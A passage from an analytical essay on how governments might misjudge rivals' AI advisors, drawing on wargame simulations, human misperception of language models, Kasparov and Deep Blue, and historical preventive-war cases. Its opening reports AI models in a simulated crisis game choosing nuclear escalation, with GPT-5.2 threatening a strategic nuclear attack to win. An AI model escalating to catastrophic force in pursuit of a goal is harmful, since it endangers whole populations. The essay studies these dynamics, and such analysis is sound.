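The worst forecasts came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 often showed restraint for many turns, and its rivals expected this to continue. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was well ahead. It took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won the game. In another game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to make an all-out conventional effort on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign.

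Some of the surprise was due to chance, because the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a harsher one. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe action. The models were also judging a fictional leader with an assigned personality, so their forecasts show how they interpret a rival's behaviour but give little evidence of how they judge AI.

### From one task to another

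GPT-5.2's opponents assumed that a pattern still held in a situation where it no longer did. People do something similar when they judge what an AI can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online volunteers how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The volunteers then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The experiment produced 18,972 judgments across 79 kinds of task.

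People often generalised in ways that would be reasonable for a person but were wrong for a model. Volunteers who saw the model Llama 2 solve a problem about household saving became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic, because someone who can do economics can nearly always add, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Llama 2 also correctly tracked which position one footballer ended up in after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about a teammate.

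Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict these changes of opinion and compared its predictions with how eight models performed. GPT-4, the most capable, did best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who demanded 99 per cent confidence. People who see a model get many hard questions right can come to trust it on questions where it fails. For the cautious users, though, scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the differences depend on the program's estimate of what people would believe.

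Later research supports the general point. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for a model. It also notes that people in Vafa and colleagues' work generalised well when judging a human. An analyst in A with a good record of judging B's generals may therefore misjudge the AI that advises them.

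This habit can lead to underrating too. Vafa and colleagues' program predicted that people would change their minds 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. Failure on an easy question made them doubt the model on harder ones, even where it might do well. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which people turned against a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though they had seen it outperform a human. A may overrate the political advice of B's AI after the system proves a famous theorem, or underrate it after the system publicly miscounts the ships in a photograph.

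*The Scaling Paradox* argues that even repeated feedback does not fully correct such errors. Workers at least see whether their own AI's answers turn out right, but A would seldom learn whether B's AI was right.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a six-game match in New York against Deep Blue, an IBM computer. Near the end of the first game, which he was winning, the machine moved a rook for no apparent reason. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it had picked one at random. According to Silver, Kasparov and his helpers studied the move and concluded that the machine had looked some twenty moves ahead and found that the natural alternative also lost.

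If this account is right, Kasparov mistook a malfunction for foresight. A state that rates its rival's AI advisors highly could likewise mistake the rival's blunder for a deliberate move.

In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and instead slowly tightened its grip on the position. Kasparov did not think a computer would play like that, and he hinted afterwards that a human had intervened. IBM denied it and later published the machine's logs. Kasparov had resigned the game, but analysts soon found that he could probably have forced a draw. The usual explanation is that he assumed the machine would not have allowed one. In terms of the bargaining examples, he conceded too much because he overrated his opponent.

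Silver thinks the random move helped to unsettle Kasparov for the rest of the match, which he lost by one point. This is plausible but hard to prove. Kasparov's complaints at the time were about the second game, and the moves in that game gave him enough reason to be alarmed. Deep Blue was stronger than the version he had beaten in 1996, so he was right to raise his opinion of it, but he was wrong about particular positions.

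### From students and champions to governments

Kasparov decided alone, with his clock running. His helpers found the draw once they had time to look, but he had already resigned. A government has analysts who can check a conclusion before ministers act on it. This checking protects A better in a slow dispute than in a crisis that lasts a few hours, and officials who share the same view of B's AI may only make one another more certain.

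Expertise may not help much either. In Barak and Costa-Gomes' experiment, the students who reasoned best about strategy seemed more inclined than the others to expect the models to choose zero, although the difference could be due to chance. Good strategists may assume that a machine will reason as they do. Experienced officials took part in the crisis games, but nobody compared their estimates with the quality of a real system.

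The students' choices are still some evidence despite the small stakes. A government would think harder than someone playing for £3, but that helps only if it has information to work with, and outsiders learn little about an advisory system. A bigger limitation is that the students faced ChatGPT as an opponent, not as an advisor. To expect a minister advised by ChatGPT to pick zero, a student must believe that ChatGPT would pick zero and that the minister asked it, understood the answer and followed it. People who overrate ChatGPT could therefore still underrate a minister who uses it.

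Students in the experiments on people stand in for officials, but A's staff might actually consult a language model similar to the ones Kim and Payne tested when assessing B's advisors. If that model treats AI as a perfect player by default, its assessment of B could be too high before it is given any intelligence. Kim warns that his results may depend on how he worded the question, so A's staff could word theirs in several ways and see whether the assessment changes.

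## Whether leaders would act on a perceived window

Suppose state A's staff conclude that state B's AI advisors will be far better than A's within two years. In the bargaining models, A attacks now if it expects a large enough decline in its relative power. But governments have often expected to decline and stayed at peace, so the models need checking against what leaders did when they thought they had a window to attack.

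### Van Evera and Lebow

*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, *International Security*, summer 1984) argues that German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they expected to do worse in a later one. Russia was enlarging its army and extending its railways towards Germany, and German planners expected this work to be finished around 1917. The German foreign secretary later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war while Germany could still win it.

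Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is another of Van Evera's cases, from *Causes of War* (1999). Japanese naval planners put their fleet at about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 and expected the figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. After the American oil embargo, Japan also could not replace most of the fuel it burned. Van Evera adds that windows do harm even when nobody attacks. A declining state hurries its diplomacy because delay weakens its position, and it has little trust in the rising state's promises.

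Lebow doubted that states act on windows of opportunity, and Germany's earlier behaviour gives him some support. Germany had a better opportunity to attack in 1905 than in 1914. Japan had just beaten Russia, and revolution had broken out in Russia, so France could expect little help from its ally. Germany challenged France's position in Morocco and got the French foreign minister removed, but it did not attack. The United States also let an opportunity pass. It had the only nuclear weapons until 1949 and a long lead afterwards, and some of its officers wanted to use them before the Soviet Union caught up. The government rejected preventive war in its main strategy paper of 1950, although it expected the lead to shrink.

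In *Between Peace and War* (1981), Lebow found that leaders who provoked crises were usually trying to escape trouble at home or abroad, and often had little evidence that the other side would give way. If so, a rival's weakness is not their main reason for acting.

The two views can be reconciled, because a closing window seems to make leaders readier to fight over a dispute they already have. Moltke had been calling for war "the sooner the better" since at least December 1912, but he got one only after an assassination in Sarajevo had started a crisis. The evidence for even this limited effect is imperfect, because officials who want a war for other reasons will also say that time is running out.

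In 1914 and 1941, the declining state could measure its decline and put a date on it. German officers counted Russian divisions and railway lines, and Japanese officers counted ships and barrels of oil. A's officers would have nothing comparable to count if the quality of advice shifted. The nearest precedent is Schlesinger's 1962 warning about Soviet "self-teaching computers", which led to the creation of an expert panel.

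### When a state might attack over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked when a state might go to war over AGI. They did not study AI advisors. They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but thought a state more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

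The newsletter Import AI quotes four main variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, with both arriving quickly and lasting.

Better advice alone would probably shift power much less than that. It might help B position its ships, but would not give it more of them. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, lists strategic decision making among the fields too complex and too subject to chance for even hugely intelligent AI to bring proportionate gains. This is his judgment, not a measurement, but few other remarks in this debate bear directly on advice. In the earlier ten-period example, A attacked over an expected loss of seven percentage points.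 Good advisors might conceivably make that much difference in a close naval contest, though nobody has shown that they would.

The change would also tend to be gradual. B's ministry can install a new model overnight, but its staff need months or years to learn when to trust it. That would give A time to improve its own advisors or strengthen its fleet. The main exception is a gradual change that A discovers all at once, as many people discovered DeepSeek's progress in January 2025.

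A lead that will soon disappear gives a rival little reason to fight. A could often close part of the gap with an open-weight model, and its leaders are unlikely to justify a war by the parts of B's lead that they can hardly observe, such as its secret data. Vaynman and Volpe expect any AI lead to be uncertain in size and duration, which also gives the state that holds it less reason to try anything dramatic.

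Open-weight models also make the scenario that most worried Burdette and Demelash less plausible, because no state has a monopoly on AI advisors to preserve by force.

A would also struggle to find something to attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it had a single building to destroy. B's advisor is software with copies in several places, and its value depends partly on what staff officers know. Destroying the data centres where B trains new models would delay the next advisor but leave the present one working. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so states will hit such buildings. But Iran was already at war, so the attack isn't evidence either way on whether a state would start a war to do so.

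How much A stands to lose depends on its method. An open attack on a nuclear-armed B risks catastrophe for somewhat better odds in a dispute over a strait, whereas A may lose almost nothing by attempting a hacking operation. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that defences deter poorly when an attacker has little to lose by trying, because it then has little reason to hold back even if the attack will probably fail.

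Beliefs about B's advisors might matter most through their effect on the last variable, the inevitability of conflict. In the ten-period example, A accepts a small decline because it can still hope for a peaceful settlement later. If A becomes certain that B will eventually attack, it loses that hope, and even a small decline is a reason to fight sooner. A could become certain of this if it rated B's advisors so highly that it took every blunder by B's navy for a deliberate probe. Burdette and Demelash's framework allows for war starting this way, but none of the historical cases clearly shows it.

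### The argument that belief is enough

According to Mueller, an AI race leads to war only if leaders come to want to use force and deterrence then fails. He argues that both depend less on how fast AI advances than on what leaders believe and expect about it. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state whose desperation led it into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might plausibly feel similarly desperate. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, draws a dilemma from Burdette and Demelash's work: officials who learn how powerful AI may become could be more willing to attack as a result.

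The best-known proposal built on such fears is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Other states would sabotage the project first, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try for a monopoly. According to the paper, the leading AI powers are already in this position.

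IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the argument into three claims that a reader can doubt separately. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that this expectation leads China to sabotage the project or threaten to. The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war.

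A rival's advisors would not normally set off this chain, because few leaders would expect to lose nearly all their power to a better-briefed cabinet. The first claim could become relevant if A cannot tell an advisor from a more powerful system. The same data centre may serve B's cabinet and train B's next model, and A could mistake a boast that AI now guides B's strategy for a claim to superintelligence. A might then attack because of a system that only drafts briefings, though this scenario is conjecture.

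How leaders now see AI is disputed. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that they treat an AI lead as all or nothing, unlike leads in older weapons. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 and still had a navy that Britain had to fear. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against America's 3,700. According to the essay, leaders are unlikely to accept similar ratios in AI, and it quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. But slogans are weak evidence of what leaders would do, and Russia has fought its wars since then for reasons other than AI.

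Mazarr, by contrast, writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest with no moment of great danger approaching. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that the US government could control a system that a private company had built.

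### No clear moment to strike

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the malfunction proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr repeated their main objections in a later essay. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Nor would either know when to act, because there is no obvious point at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable. They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

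False alarms could accumulate quickly. As an invented example, suppose A reviews B's progress every month, and each review has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that B has reached the critical point. If the errors are independent, A has a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in five years. If B reviews A's progress in the same way, the chance that at least one of them has a false alarm over the same period is 70 per cent.

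This objection is only partly reassuring. It shows that threats of sabotage would be a poor way to keep the peace, but a government could still adopt this policy and attack by mistake. With AI advisors, the lack of a threshold probably favours inaction, because an official who wants A to attack has to persuade colleagues that this month is different from last month, and a slow improvement in B's briefings is weak evidence of that.

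Lonergan (2025), a political scientist at Columbia University, raises a similar problem in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. A state that wants to deter a rival from developing superintelligence may have no reliable sign that the rival is near a tipping point. She also questions the assumption that a state that develops a system will adopt it effectively. Her essay covers existing military AI, including systems that recommend courses of action, so it is more directly relevant to AI advisors than most of this literature.

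She argues that AI's effects on deterrence will differ by use and circumstance, not that they will be small. Better predictions of what a rival will do could strengthen deterrence if the algorithms are reliable and their data fairly unbiased. Secrecy weakens it, because a state that hides what its systems can do has trouble making credible threats with them. A single belief that "B is ahead in AI" would lump these effects together.

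### What nuclear weapons leave unchanged

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues addresses the size of the power shift. He argues that even very advanced AI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a rival, the state would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A worried rival could add decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, or find ways to deliver warheads without missiles.

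Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside America's or China's but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. He concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring the kind of sudden military advantage that justifies panic.

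If Fearon is right, better advice for B gives a nuclear-armed A little reason to fear for its survival. Good advisors would presumably explain how many things could go wrong in a disarming strike, which should discourage B from attempting one, so A has more to fear from a bad advisor that B's leaders trust.

His argument holds better for some states and stakes than for others. He allows that AI could help a state take territory from a rival that has no nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that does, and the disputed strait might count as marginal. In the auction comparison, a bidder gains a great deal by learning the other's limit, so B's leaders would value a system that could estimate how much risk A would run. He does not discuss this use for advisors. It might make A bargain more cautiously or guard its cabinet papers more closely, but it is a weak reason to start a war.

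*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) accepts that fears of an AI-enabled first strike could be unfounded, but warns that they might still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a leader would be unlikely to plan a first strike in peacetime merely because the odds had improved, and worries more about a crisis in which both governments are afraid. In 1914, too, a closing window seems to have influenced leaders during a crisis.

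Mueller and Mazarr wrote or co-wrote several of these papers, and RAND published most of them, so the papers are less independent of one another than they appear. Nearly all of them are reasoned arguments, so their agreement does not amount to repeated findings.

### What a government might do short of war

Hurried adoption has the best historical support. American fears of Soviet cybernetics and Japanese reasoning machines led to panels and research programmes. A government that overrates B's advisors today can respond much faster by buying a system. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to weaken safety practices. In a race for advisors, A might cut its trials from a year to a month and put a system into service before anyone knows where it fails. A's belief that B's decisions were improving could then lead A to make worse decisions than it did without AI. B might take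 A's hurry as a sign that A had found something valuable, and hurry too.

An AI advisor rushed into use would do less damage if leaders ignored it. AI Frontiers calls it very unlikely that a leader would consult an AI about launching nuclear weapons, because politicians trust their own judgment and voters distrust machines. That seems plausible for the final decision, but the system could still do harm earlier by shaping the reports and options that reach the leader.

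Espionage is the natural response for a government that does not know how good its rival's advisors are. Mueller expects it to be a priority for China if China chooses to follow the United States closely rather than race it. Spying can remove a false fear, although partial intelligence can also create one. Ben Buchanan described another risk in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). A government that finds a rival's hackers in its network often cannot tell whether they came to gather information or to cause damage. If, during a crisis, B found A's hackers inside the system that briefs its cabinet, it would have good reason to assume they planned to sabotage it.

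Sabotage is more plausible than open attack because a state can hope to hide it. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for some time before outsiders identified it in 2010. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation may not deter a state that expects to stay hidden, though an operation small enough to hide may achieve little. These arguments concern attacks on a rival's AI industry. The evidence that a state would sabotage an advisor is weaker and comes mainly from the CSIS players who wanted to confuse Purple's systems.

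A would also be exposed to the consequences of corrupting B's data. In a crisis, B's leaders would make decisions using false information, and might see a fleet that was not there. A state that wanted calm might therefore prefer its rival's advisors to work properly.

Bolder bargaining takes the least effort, since A only has to ask for more. It follows most directly from a belief that B is badly advised, or that A's system is better for now but B will catch up. Germany's challenge to France in 1905 shows how a government can exploit an opening this way without intending to fight. AI Frontiers suggests that a leader who thought his military AI was 85 per cent better than his rival's might feel invincible. The bargaining models, the study of secret alliances and the behaviour of teams with a cyber exploit all give some support for expecting this response, although none involved AI advisors.

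Offering B less is also the response most likely to lead to a war that nobody planned, because A only has to offer less than B thinks it can win by fighting. A preventive war over advisors alone would require A to identify a threshold, find a target and decide to attack, and none of the sources cited here describes a case in which a state fought one.

### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a way to make windows matter less. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. Their strategy for the United States is mainly to make the country's AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as these change. They want the United States to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep its options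 open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

The two parts address different fears. B would gain less from a quick attack if it could not destroy A's AI that way, and A would have less reason to strike before B got its own AI if A could cope with whatever that AI made possible. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" has a similar aim and adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

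Riding out B's lead in AI advisors would mean making sure that A could withstand B getting good advice. A could practise running a crisis with its own AI switched off, keep a second system that shares no data with the first, and vary its naval movements to make B's forecasts less useful. A might then have little reason to hurry, even if it learned that B's advisors were excellent. These measures would also help if A had overrated B, because they guard against failures of A's own system.

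These preparations have drawbacks, however. Mueller points out that a state pays for protection in advance, whether or not an attack comes, and that private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. An attempt to counter B's AI could look threatening if it involved new weapons. Resilience also does little to prevent bolder bargaining. A government that felt safe from its rival's advisors might make lower offers, so the preparations that reduced A's fear could also make it overconfident.
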